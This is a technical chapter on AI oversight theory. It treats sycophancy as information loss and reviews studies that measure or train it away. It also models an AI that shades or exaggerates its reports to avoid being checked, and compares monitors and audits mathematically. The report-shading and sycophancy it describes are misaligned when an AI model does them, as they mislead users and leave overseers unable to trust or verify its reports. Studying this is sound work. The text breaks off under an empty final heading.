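Sycophancy garbles what a model knows when the model sometimes replaces its own conclusion with the user's view, whether or not that view is true. Not all sycophancy does this. A model can also shade its answers by a fixed rule, which a user who knows the rule could reverse. And if the user knows something about the question, moving towards her view may be correct. Here the user is the overseer, and the model's private signal replaces the honest review in the earlier examples. That signal is the conclusion the model would have reported if she had expressed no view.

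### Repeating the user's view at random

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) treats a sycophantic model as a mixture that repeats the user's view with probability $\lambda$, regardless of its private signal, and otherwise reports that signal.

Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely. The private signal is right 80% of the time, the user's view is unrelated to the truth, and $\lambda$ is one half. The model's answers are then right

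$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 65\%$$

of the time. If the user's view is "yes", the rewriting table $K$ keeps every private "yes" and turns a private "no" into "yes" with probability one half. Nothing in the table depends on the true answer, so the model's answer is a garbling of its private signal.

The user can do a little better than the 65% suggests because she knows her own view. If she believes "yes", the model answers "yes" 90% of the time when that is correct and 60% of the time when it isn't. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, compared with 4 for the private signal. But the model says "no" only when its private signal was "no", so disagreement keeps the full likelihood ratio of 4. The AI that blindly turned half of all fails into passes had the same effect on the review. Somebody who sees the answer without knowing the user's view has to give both answers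 a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

For the user who loves her business plan, "yes" means the plan is sound. Suppose she gains 1 by going ahead with a sound plan and loses 1 by going ahead with a faulty one. Her average gain is $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$ if she follows the honest advice and $0.45 - 0.30 = 0.15$ if she follows the sycophantic advice.

The result changes for outsiders if the user's view is related to the truth. If the user is right 95% of the time, the model's answers are right 87.5% of the time, which is better than its private signal. The answers can't be a garbling of that signal alone, because the user's view adds information about the state. This is a state-dependent distortion of the kind described earlier, and it helps only people who don't already know what the user thinks. The user herself still receives a garbling, because once her view is fixed, the model's rule for replacing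 answers depends only on the private signal.

The mixture is a simplification, but Mytsyk and colleagues saw something like it in their model's output. The model's written reasoning often argued for one conclusion, but its final line gave the opposite answer. In those cases, a reader could still find the private signal in the reasoning.

### A reward that falls when answers lose information

If sycophancy is a garbling, a reward that falls whenever answers are garbled should discourage it. Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004 as a way to score survey answers that nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. Let $\bar{x}_j$ be the share of respondents who give answer $j$, and $\bar{y}_j$ the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. A respondent who gives answer $k$ and predicts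 shares $y_j$ scores

$$\log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log \frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}.$$

The first term is the information score, which is positive if the answer is more common than respondents predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. If everyone predicts that 45% will say "yes" but 60% do, the information score is about 0.29 for "yes" and −0.32 for "no", and everyone's prediction score is about −0.05.

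Honest answers do well because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone whose private signal is "yes" has a reason to think that "yes" is common and that others, some of whom have the opposite signal, will underestimate how common it is. So from her point of view, "yes" is the answer most likely to be more common than people predict.

In training, the model generated 64 responses to the same prompt, which contained a question and a user's opinion about it, and each response served as a respondent. Training made the responses with above-average scores more likely, without using correct answers or human ratings.

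Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, as the group becomes large, repeating the user's view earns less on average than reporting the private signal, whether the other responses are honest or sycophantic at any rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. They also proved that if all the responses coordinate by putting their private signals through the same table $K$, and make the best predictions they can, their average information score is at most what honest answers would earn. The score is strictly lower if two different signals can lead to the same answer. This is true of the sycophantic mixture, since a private "yes" and a private "no" can both come out as "yes". If every response repeats the user's view, the information score is zero.

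Prelec had already stated that a garbling in Blackwell's sense earns a lower score, and Mytsyk and colleagues supplied a proof along with the conditions under which the loss is strict. One might expect that proof to use the data-processing inequality, the standard result that altering a signal without consulting the state cannot increase the Shannon information it carries about the state. If $Y$ is a garbling of $X$, then

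$$I(\text{state}; Y) \le I(\text{state}; X).$$

In the 80% example, the private signal carries 0.28 bits of information about the right answer. The sycophantic answer carries 0.09 bits for the user and 0.07 bits for someone who doesn't know her view.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) builds payment schemes on this property. The schemes pay each person according to how much information her report shares with someone else's, so processing the signals reduces the payment. The paper also shows that the Bayesian Truth Serum fits the same framework. Mytsyk and colleagues instead use Gibbs' inequality in their proof, by which the expected logarithm of a forecast is highest when the forecast matches the true distribution. The data-processing inequality would give the same bound. The average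 information score in their proof equals the information an answer carries about the model's distribution of answers, beyond what another response's private signal already carries, and garbling the answer can't increase that.

That distribution of answers is the "state" in these theorems. The theorems don't involve the truth, so if the model believes something false, the reward preserves the error. A group in which every response reports its private signal honestly also gets the same reward as one in which every response reports the opposite, because reversing every answer loses no information. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to lead to full reversal, since the model starts out mostly honest and any mixture of honest and reversed answers scores worse.

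The theorems also assume that the responses are independent draws with a shared prior, and that whether a response is sycophantic doesn't depend on its private signal. They compare expected rewards averaged over many questions, and sycophancy can still earn more than honesty on individual questions. In one constructed case, the model privately favours the user's answer 90% of the time but its predictions stay near 50%. Always repeating the user then earns an information score of 0.59, against 0.37 for honesty. The theorems also don't prove that training will lower $\lambda$.

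In the main experiment, it did appear to. The experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, and 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with an opinion attached. In one example, a user says they live in Yangon and that it is the capital of Myanmar. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, and accuracy without it fell by 2 percentage points. The share of changed answers is a rough stand-in for $\lambda$ because it misses cases where the model would have agreed with the user anyway.

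It is less clear whether the penalty for garbling caused the improvement. Rewarding only the prediction score, which ignores the answer a response gives, still cut the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this. Rewarding only the information score made the model give the same answer to everything, which fits their theory because nothing then kept the predictions accurate. On the same questions, three of the four other small models they tried changed little, and for the fourth they had to choose the saved version by hand. They ran each setup once. A simpler method that trains on correct answers brought the share of changed answers down to 1% with about one eightieth of the computing, so the truth serum's main advantage is that it needs no answer key.

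### Shading that a user could undo

A model can be sycophantic by shifting its conclusion toward what the user expects. Suppose a user expects some quantity to be 10, and the model estimates 14 but reports 12. If she knows that the model always halves the gap between its estimate and her expectation, she can double the gap between the report and her expectation to recover 14. The report and the estimate are then garblings of each other, so she loses no information.

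Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study this kind of shading. In their model, a user and an AI company share a normally distributed prior about an unknown number. The AI observes the number with random error and forms its best estimate, which lies a distance $T$ from the prior mean. It then reports a distance $r(T)$. They call the report sycophantic if it is closer to the prior mean than the AI's estimate, and exaggerated if it is further away.

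The user doesn't know how good the AI is on her topic. It may be as precise as the company advertises, or it may be less precise. If it is as precise as advertised, it reports its estimate truthfully. If it is less precise, the company has chosen the rule $r$ in advance. She knows the rule but not which AI she has. After reading the report, she may check it, which reveals the true number. The company wants her to be as confident as possible that she has the precise AI, and it gets no reward for agreement itself.

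Cheng and Reshidi show that the company's best rule minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_r \,\|\, P_H) + D_0\, \mathbb{E}[\alpha] + \frac{1}{2 v_H}\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\alpha\, (r(T) - T)^2\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that she checks a given report. The first term measures how much the weaker AI's reports, with distribution $Q_r$, differ from those of the precise AI, with distribution $P_H$. The second is the cost of being checked even when honest, since a less precise AI tends to land further from the truth. The third is the added cost when a check catches a report that the rule has moved, and it is larger when the precise AI's remaining uncertainty, $v_H$, is small.

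If the user checks every report with the same probability, the second term is constant and the company mainly wants the reports to look like the precise AI's. A precise source relies on its own evidence and often gives estimates far from the prior, whereas a weak source's honest estimates cluster near the prior because it relies on it. To look precise, the weaker AI has to move its answers away from what the user believes, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

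In the paper's numerical example, the precise AI gives its own evidence a weight of 0.97 in its estimate, and the weaker AI gives its own a weight of 0.3. With no checking, the best rule multiplies every departure from the prior by about 1.8. Checking a quarter of reports lowers the factor to about 1.19, and checking all of them lowers it to about 1.06. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the factor never reaches 1.

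The weaker AI's best rule can become sycophantic if the user checks surprising answers more often. Each check lowers the AI's reputation somewhat, even if it has been honest, so it has a reason to give answers near the user's prior, which draw fewer checks. In the example, the probability of a check rises from zero for an answer that matches the prior to nearly a quarter for a very surprising one. The best rule is then sycophantic for about 85% of the AI's estimates. It exaggerates the rest, which are so far from the prior that exaggerating them barely raises the chance of a check. More generally, on any fixed range of estimates where checking rises with surprise, the best rule is sycophantic throughout if the advertised precision is high enough. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best rule.

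Cheng and Reshidi assume that every rule is strictly increasing, so two different estimates never produce the same report. A user who knew the rule and which AI she faced could therefore undo the shading. Cheng and Reshidi defend this assumption by arguing that stronger evidence should never produce a weaker report. An AI that described every estimate between 10 and 14 as "about what you expected" would violate it, and no user could recover the estimates.

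The user also doesn't know which AI she faces, so she can't fully undo the shading. Under the halving rule, a report of 12 might be the precise AI's honest estimate or the weaker AI's estimate of 14 shaded down to 12. If both AIs were honest, a report of 12 would always mean an estimate of 12.

Some evidence suggests that people correct for a slant they expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing savings between investments or forecasting share prices. Participants stated their initial leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot raised 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

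Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect the usual amount of sycophancy and discount it, so only a larger amount misleads them. With a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap no longer narrowed, but it was no wider than without a chatbot. People who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for others. That fits the explanation, but frequent users may differ in other ways, and the experiment measured decisions, not how much of the chatbot's information people recovered.

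A user can subtract a slant only if she can predict it. If its size varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, the variation acts as noise. In the random mixture, even a user who knows that $\lambda$ is one half can't tell which of the answers that agree with her were only repeating her view.

### When the user's view is evidence

So far, the model has had no good reason to move towards the user's answer, but users often have relevant knowledge. Suppose the user is right 90% of the time, the model's private signal is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in the user's favour, so she is right 69% of the time. A model that gives the most accurate answer it can should always agree with her.

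This is correct updating, but it still completely garbles the private signal, because she learns nothing from an answer that always matches her view. If the model had reported its private signal instead, she could have raised her confidence from 90% to 97% when it agreed and lowered it to 69% when it didn't. The model can avoid this loss by stating a probability, since 97% or 69% would reveal which signal it had. Sycophancy is therefore a separate question from garbling, because it depends on what the evidence supports rather than on what the user can learn.

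To measure sycophancy, researchers have to separate it from reasonable updating of this kind. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for probabilities when the same question came with no opinion, with an opinion from a named third party, and with that opinion from the user. The questions had no certain answer, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They counted only the extra shift when the opinion came from the user instead of the third party as sycophancy. On a log-odds scale, this shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. The comparison assumes that the user knows no more about the question than the third party, a stranger given a randomly chosen first name.

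Atwell and colleagues also compared each model's final probability with the one Bayes' rule implies from the model's other stated probabilities. The user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already moved too far in response to evidence, but usually reduced it when the model had moved too little. In the second case, the opinion pushed the model in the right direction without giving it a good reason to move, so less sycophancy would have made those answers less consistent with the model's own stated beliefs.

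Training models to follow Bayes' rule more closely had a similar complication. One version of this training cut the smallest Llama model's extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but much of that improvement came from the model shifting more towards the third party. That shift rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total movement towards an expressed opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) instead discarded any prompts that added relevant evidence. The prompts expressed varying degrees of belief in 349 factual claims, and the study measured how far the belief expressed in a model's answer moved with the user's. A score of 20 means the model's expressed belief moved about a fifth as far as the user's, again in log odds. Among the leading models in August 2026, scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28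 for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Scores were higher, from 17 to 70, when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. Claude Fable 5 scored 19 on those tasks.

A high score doesn't by itself show that information is missing. If a model always adds a fifth of the user's log odds to its own, a user who knows this can subtract it, just as she could undo the halving rule. Two models can have the same score even if one shifts every answer by a predictable amount and the other occasionally drops its own estimate entirely. To find out how much garbling there is, one would also need to measure how much the shift varies around its average.

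Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether models defer to a user's claim mainly because a user made it. They took multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. Four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed the claim more often when it came from a user than from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from an apparently reliable source. When a user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that the models gave the user's claim too much weight as evidence, and were not just trying to please the user.

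A model can also look less sycophantic because it is more stubborn. In a test that included questions the models had first answered wrongly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also rejected corrections it should have accepted. Instructions not to defer to the user also reduced deference to reliable sources, and the two reductions correlated at 0.87 across the leading models.

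Shapira and colleagues then examined the weights of two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities stayed largely intact, but the models also became less willing to accept correct information from experts, reference works and software tools. When they repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same.

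A model that ignored every claim in its prompt would have a $\lambda$ of 0. Its answers would preserve what it had learned in training but leave out what the user, an expert or a tool had just told it, so they would be a garbling of the full evidence available to it. A test for sycophancy therefore needs to include cases where the model should change its answer. Shapira and colleagues' results concern factual questions. They found no consistent evidence that the same weights support excessive praise of a user's work, so a model that praises a bad business plan may be doing so for other reasons.

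## When is one oversight channel better than another for every decision?

One oversight channel is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when noise could turn its signals into the other's. So far, we have used this test to compare a signal with an altered version of itself. A designer choosing between two monitors, or deciding how much of a report to keep, must compare channels with different origins. The comparisons below assume that the AI behaves the same way under either channel, because training an AI on a signal can change its behavior and reverse the ranking.

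### Cases that need no calculation

Suppose an overseer can read either a model's answer alone or the answer together with its written reasoning. Discarding the reasoning is a rewriting rule that doesn't depend on the state, so seeing both is at least as good for every decision as seeing the answer alone. This holds even if the reasoning is often misleading, as long as she knows how often.

For the same reason, a full report is at least as useful for every decision as any score computed from it. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) proves that the public reports one can produce from a raw monitoring signal are exactly its garblings.

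An extra signal can't make a well-informed overseer worse off, but it may not help. Mahran shows that if monitors only sort inputs into classes, adding a monitor sharpens the evaluation only if it separates two inputs that no existing monitor separates. Two monitors may each separate inputs that the other puts in the same class, in which case neither is better for every decision. Mahran expects this to be the usual situation.

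Those monitors make no random errors. With noisy monitors, even adding a copy of an existing one can help if the two make errors independently. Suppose two independent reviews each pass 90% of sound work and 10% of faulty work. In the basic decision, where accepting sound work gains 1 and accepting faulty work loses 1, the pair is worth 0.4, the same as one review, because work on which the reviews disagree is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If accepting faulty work loses 4, the overseer should accept only what both reviews pass. She then averages $0.405 - 4 \times 0.005 = 0.385$, compared with 0.25 from one review.

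Less noise dominates more noise if the noise is symmetric. Liu considers two audits that examine the same quality but flip their verdicts at different rates, $\varepsilon_P < \varepsilon_Q < 1/2$. Flipping the cleaner audit's verdicts again with probability

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon_Q - \varepsilon_P}{1 - 2\varepsilon_P}$$

produces the noisier audit. The original review is a perfect review with 10% of its verdicts flipped. To get one with 30% flipped, $\delta$ has to be $0.2/0.8$, or one quarter, as in the random flips described earlier. The argument works for any number of states because the same $\delta$ applies in all of them.

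### Two reviews that neither dominates

The likelihood-ratio test for altered reviews works for any two channels with two states and two verdicts. Channel A dominates channel B exactly when both of B's likelihood ratios lie within the range of A's, because mixing A's verdicts only averages their likelihood ratios.

This test can fail to rank channels, as two garblings from earlier show. The noisy review flips a quarter of the original verdicts at random, and the lenient review blindly turns half of all fails into passes.

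| Review | Sound work passes | Faulty work passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 70% | 30% | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| Lenient | 95% | 55% | 1.73 | 0.11 |

A pass from the noisy review is stronger evidence of sound work than a pass from the lenient one, but a fail from the lenient review is stronger evidence of faulty work. Neither review's range of posteriors contains the other's, so which review is better depends on the payoffs.

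| Payoff for accepting sound work | Payoff for accepting faulty work | Value of noisy review | Value of lenient review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.55 | 0.675 |

When accepting faulty work has a payoff of −2, accepting what the noisy review passes gives an average payoff of $0.35 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.05$. The same policy with the lenient review would average $0.475 - 2 \times 0.275 = -0.075$, so an overseer using that review rejects everything. When accepting sound work has a payoff of 2, the lenient review is better because it fails so little sound work.

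More generally, suppose the overseer gains 1 by accepting sound work and loses $c$ by accepting faulty work. The lenient review is better when $c$ is between 1/9 and 1, and the noisy review is better when $c$ is between 1 and 7/3. When $c$ is below 1/9 or above 7/3, both reviews are useless because the overseer does the same thing whatever the verdict. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about medical classification, where the ranking of two sources can change with the level of risk at which a doctor intervenes. The paper treats the lack of a general ranking as the correct conclusion, not a limitation of the method.

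A designer need not choose between these two reviews if a more detailed one is available. Suppose a three-verdict review gives "pass" to 70% of sound work and 30% of faulty work, "unclear" to 25% of each, and "fail" to the rest. Counting "unclear" as a fail gives the noisy review, and counting it as a pass gives the lenient one. The three-verdict review dominates both, and it is the least informative review that does. It lets an overseer decide how to treat "unclear" once she knows the payoffs.

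The range test is not enough if the better channel might have more than two verdicts. Suppose a spot check examines one piece of work in ten, always judges it correctly, and reports the rest as "unchecked". Its likelihood ratios run from zero to infinity, but in the basic decision it is worth only 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the original review, so it doesn't dominate the original review. The original doesn't dominate the spot check either, because if accepting faulty work loses 20, the original is worth nothing and the spot check is still worth 0.05.

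Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give a test from Blackwell's work that covers any number of verdicts when there are two states. Let $p$ be the overseer's probability that the work is sound after she sees the signal, and for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 calculate

$$S(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(t - p,\, 0)\right],$$

the average amount by which her belief falls short of $t$. One channel dominates another exactly when its $S(t)$ is at least as large at every threshold. Each threshold corresponds to an accept-or-reject decision, in which she accepts work if $p$ is above $t$. With two states, a channel that is at least as good in all such decisions is therefore at least as good in every decision, including those with many possible actions.

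### Accuracy and mutual information

When half of the work is sound, the noisy and lenient reviews each give the right verdict on 70% of it, so accuracy can't show which review is better. Accuracy treats approving unsound work and rejecting sound work as equally bad, so it measures usefulness only for decisions where the two errors do equal harm.

Mutual information, also called Shannon information, does rank the lenient review above the noisy one, with 0.17 bits about whether the work is sound against 0.12. But the overseer who loses 2 on faulty work gains 0.05 from the noisy review and nothing from the lenient one. The lenient review's additional information comes mostly from its fail verdicts, which are reliable, but she would have rejected that work anyway.

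By the data-processing inequality, one channel can dominate another only if it has at least as much mutual information, but having more doesn't guarantee dominance. In Rauh and colleagues' example, the unblurred sensor carries at least as much information as the blurred one whatever the prior probabilities of the states, but is worse for one decision.

### Several kinds of fault

An overseer often needs to know what is wrong with the work, not just whether something is wrong. With three states, such as sound work, fault A and fault B, each signal has two likelihood ratios relative to sound work, one for each fault. We can plot these two ratios as a point on a plane. A channel with three signals gives three points, which form a triangle unless they lie on a line.

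Garbling averages these points, so every point of a garbled channel must lie inside the triangle. Liu proves the converse, that any channel whose points all lie inside the triangle is a garbling. The result extends to any number of states, as long as the better channel has as many signals as there are states and its points form a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in other dimensions. With two states the simplex is a line segment, which gives the range test.

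The proof also says how to do the garbling. Let state 0 be sound work, and write the point for a target signal $y$ as a weighted average of the corners, with weights $\lambda_j(y)$ that add up to 1. The probability of replacing source signal $x_j$ with $y$ is

$$K(y \mid x_j) = \frac{Q(y \mid 0)\, \lambda_j(y)}{P(x_j \mid 0)}.$$

If a point lies outside the triangle, at least one weight is negative. A garbling would then need a negative probability, so none exists.

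In one of Liu's examples, a monitor is worse than another at diagnosing every fault but is still not a garbling of it. When the work has a fault, each monitor diagnoses it correctly with some probability and otherwise gives a random report. When the work is sound, the report is always random. A random report is "clear" 10% of the time, "fault A" 45% of the time and "fault B" 45% of the time. The stronger monitor diagnoses fault A with probability 0.4 and fault B with probability 0.8, while the weaker monitor does so with probabilities 0.39 and 0.1.

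| State | Stronger monitor: clear / A / B | Weaker monitor: clear / A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work | 10% / 45% / 45% | 10% / 45% / 45% |
| Fault A | 6% / 67% / 27% | 6.1% / 66.5% / 27.5% |
| Fault B | 2% / 9% / 89% | 9% / 40.5% / 50.5% |

The weaker monitor's reports can't be reproduced from the stronger monitor's. The reproduction would have to include some "fault A" reports when the work is sound. To match how often the weaker monitor reports "fault A" when fault A is present, 98.6% of those false reports would have to start as "fault A" reports from the stronger monitor. To match how often it reports "fault A" when fault B is present, 39.4% would have to start as "fault B" reports from the stronger monitor. These shares add up to 138%, but they can't exceed 100%.

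In general, let $q_i$ be the probability that a random report names fault $i$, and let $\theta_i$ and $\eta_i$ be the stronger and weaker monitors' probabilities of diagnosing it. The weaker monitor is a garbling exactly when no $\eta_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$ and

$$\sum_i q_i\left(1 - \frac{\eta_i}{\theta_i}\right) + \max_i \frac{\eta_i}{\theta_i} \le 1.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 1.38. The condition would always hold if every diagnosis were weaker by the same factor. It fails here because one diagnosis is weakened far more than the other.

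By Blackwell's theorem, some overseer must prefer the weaker monitor. Suppose the work is equally likely to be sound, have fault A, or have fault B. The overseer can let it continue, for a payoff of 0, or stop it. Stopping sound work loses 3.2, stopping fault A gains 2, and stopping fault B gains 1. With the stronger monitor, she should never stop the work, although the decision is very close after either fault report. With the weaker monitor, she should stop after a "fault A" report, which gives her an average payoff of about 0.1. Because the weaker monitor often reports fault B as fault A, the chance that some fault is present after a "fault A" report is 70%, compared with 63% for the stronger monitor.

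Comparing states two at a time is not enough either. In another example from Liu, state 0 is honest work, states 1 and 2 are two kinds of misconduct, and each audit gives a "low" or "high" signal.

| State | Symmetric audit gives "low" | Lopsided audit gives "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 50% | 50% |
| Misconduct 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Misconduct 2 | 80% | 73.3% |

For any two of these states, the symmetric audit's range of likelihood ratios contains the lopsided audit's. Between the two kinds of misconduct, for example, the range is 1/4 to 4 for the symmetric audit and 6/11 to 9/4 for the lopsided one. An overseer who had already ruled out any one state would do at least as well with the symmetric audit as with the lopsided one in every decision.

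When all three states are possible, the symmetric audit can't distinguish misconduct from honest work if the two kinds of misconduct are equally likely. They shift its signal by the same amount in opposite directions, so "low" is as common under misconduct as under honest work. Suppose the three states are equally likely. Continuing yields 2 if the work is honest and 0 otherwise, while intervening yields 1 for either kind of misconduct and 0 for honest work. The symmetric audit leaves the overseer indifferent between continuing and intervening after either signal, so she averages 2/3, the same as with no audit. With the lopsided audit, she should intervene after "low" and continue after "high", which averages 32/45, or about 0.71.

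### Pooling many audits

An overseer can often repeat an audit, and channels that are unranked after one use can become ranked after many. Blackwell asked in 1951 when many independent samples from one channel dominate equally many from another, even though single samples are unranked. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) took up this question in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*.

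In one example from Mu and colleagues, the signal is a number between 0 and 1. In terms of oversight, a review gives faulty work a score drawn uniformly from that range, and gives sound work a score $s$ with density $1/2 + s$, so higher scores are more common. The alternative is a pass-or-fail verdict that passes half of the faulty work and 63% of the sound work. Passing every score above one half would pass half of the faulty work but only 62.5% of the sound work, so the score narrowly fails to dominate the verdict. Mu and colleagues show that a large enough sample of scores does dominate an equally large sample of verdicts.

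Their general answer for two states uses Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how different two distributions are. For states $s$ and $s'$ and a number $t > 0$ other than 1, the divergence is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{t-1} \log \sum_x P(x \mid s)^t\, P(x \mid s')^{1-t}.$$

As $t$ grows, $R_t$ depends more on the signals that most strongly favour $s$, and in the limit it equals the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. Except in certain borderline cases, one channel dominates another in large samples exactly when its divergence is higher for every $t$ and for both orderings of the two states. Divergences add across independent samples, so repetition doesn't change which channel has the higher divergence.

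The noisy and lenient reviews stay unranked however often the overseer repeats them. Ten passes from the noisy review are stronger evidence than ten passes from the lenient one, but ten fails are weaker evidence, and the same holds for any other number. For some other pairs of channels, repetition can produce a ranking, but adding another sample can undo it. Mu and colleagues found a case in which two samples from one channel dominate two from another, but three don't dominate three.

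They conjectured that similar conditions would be sufficient for more than two states. Liu disproved this in 2026 by showing that the symmetric audit meets all the conjectured conditions, but no number of symmetric audits dominates the same number of lopsided ones.

The proof uses the case where every lopsided audit in a block of $n$ comes out "high". The two likelihood ratios relative to honest work have the product $(16/25)^n$ for this block and for every sequence of $n$ symmetric audits. Averaging sequences with different ratios would make the product larger, so a garbling could produce the all-"high" block only from a symmetric sequence with exactly the same two ratios. That would require $4^{2m} = 9^n$ for some whole number $m$, which is impossible because a power of 4 is never divisible by 3.

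In the decision described above, the lopsided audit does not stay better when the overseer audits the same work twice. Two matching signals from the symmetric audit suggest misconduct, and the overseer's average rises to 0.79, compared with 0.73 for two lopsided audits. Liu's theorem guarantees only that, for each number of audits, the lopsided audits are better in some decision, perhaps an unusual one.

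An earlier theorem limits how much the counterexample matters. In *Matrix majorization in large samples*, Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023) proved the many-state result under a slightly stronger assumption, which requires strict inequality in some comparisons where the conjecture allowed ties. They didn't know whether any pair of channels met the conjecture's assumption but not theirs. Liu's pair does, because its two audits tie on one of these comparisons. The comparison divides each signal's probability under honest work by the geometric mean of its probabilities under the two kinds of misconduct, and the largest value is 1.25 for both audits.

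The counterexample therefore depends on an exact tie. Farooq and colleagues' theorem implies that after replacing any fixed share of the lopsided audit's signals, however small, with pure noise, enough symmetric audits would dominate the same number of lopsided ones. Liu also identifies cases where the conjecture holds. In one, the work consists of separate parts, each either sound or faulty, and each part has an independent test, so the comparison reduces to several two-state problems.

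### How much an unranked channel can lose

When neither channel dominates, an overseer may still want to know how much she could lose by choosing one over the other. The statistician Lucien Le Cam's concept of deficiency measures how closely one channel can imitate another. In Liu's notation for finite channels, the deficiency of $P$ relative to $Q$ is

$$d(P, Q) = \min_K \max_{\text{state}} \sum_y \left| Q(y \mid \text{state}) - \sum_x P(x \mid \text{state})\, K(y \mid x) \right|.$$

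It is zero exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$. Otherwise, it is the error that remains in the worst state after choosing the best rewriting table.

Deficiency limits how much value the overseer loses by having $P$ instead of $Q$, by nearly the same argument as the first half of Blackwell's theorem. Suppose all payoffs are between −1 and 1. An overseer with $P$ can run her signal through the best $K$ and then follow the rule she would have used with $Q$. In each state, the probabilities of the signals she acts on differ from those under $Q$ by at most $d$ in total, so her expected payoff is at most $d$ lower. A better rule might reduce the loss further.

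The best way to approximate the lenient review from the noisy one is to keep every pass and turn half of the fails into passes. This gives pass rates of 85% and 65%, each 10 percentage points away from the lenient review's 95% and 55%. The pass and fail probabilities are therefore each off by 0.1, which adds up to a deficiency of 0.2. In the other direction, keeping all of the lenient review's fails and turning a third of its passes into fails gives pass rates of 63.3% and 36.7% and a deficiency of about 0.13.

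For Liu's audits, the symmetric audit can imitate the lopsided one to within 3.3 percentage points in every state, a deficiency of about 0.067. Payoffs between 0 and 2 have the same spread as payoffs between −1 and 1, so 0.067 is the most an overseer could lose in the decision about intervening. Her actual loss is 2/45, about 0.044. With more audits, the deficiency shrinks towards zero, even though the symmetric audits never dominate the lopsided ones. This is because a long enough block of symmetric audits nearly reveals the state, and anyone who knows the state can imitate any channel.

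Feng and colleagues propose a different measure for forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. The informativeness gap of one predictor over another is its largest advantage across all decisions in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes. If both predictors are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other forecasts, the gap is

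$$2 \max_t \left[ S_1(t) - S_2(t) \right],$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the average shortfalls defined earlier.

An overseer who knows the pass rates can turn each verdict into a calibrated forecast of whether the work is sound. The forecast is 70% or 30% with the noisy review, and 63% or 10% with the lenient review. The gap in favour of the lenient review is 0.1, which occurs when the overseer should accept anything with at least a 30% chance of being sound. The gap in favour of the noisy review is 0.067, which occurs when that threshold is 63%. Reporting both gaps shows that each review is better for some decisions, which a single score would not show.

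The measure also covers miscalibrated predictors by assuming that users take the forecasts at face value, which can greatly change a predictor's value. Suppose a predictor gives a 49% chance of being sound to work that is always sound, and a 51% chance to work that is always faulty. Someone who knew this could tell the two apart perfectly, but someone who accepts any work rated above 50% would be wrong every time and would do better with a predictor that always says 50%. Feng and colleagues use a similar pair of predictors to prove that no measure that tracks the gap can be continuous, since a tiny change in the forecasts can change every decision.

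The study tested four language models on forecasting the weather and the price of Bitcoin. It compared the gap with two common scores: the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, and expected calibration error, which is the average difference between forecasts and actual frequencies. In some cases these scores disagreed or nearly tied, while the gap favoured one model more clearly. Several standard recalibration methods reduced calibration error but made the forecasts less useful for decisions in a substantial share of the tasks.

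### With unlimited data

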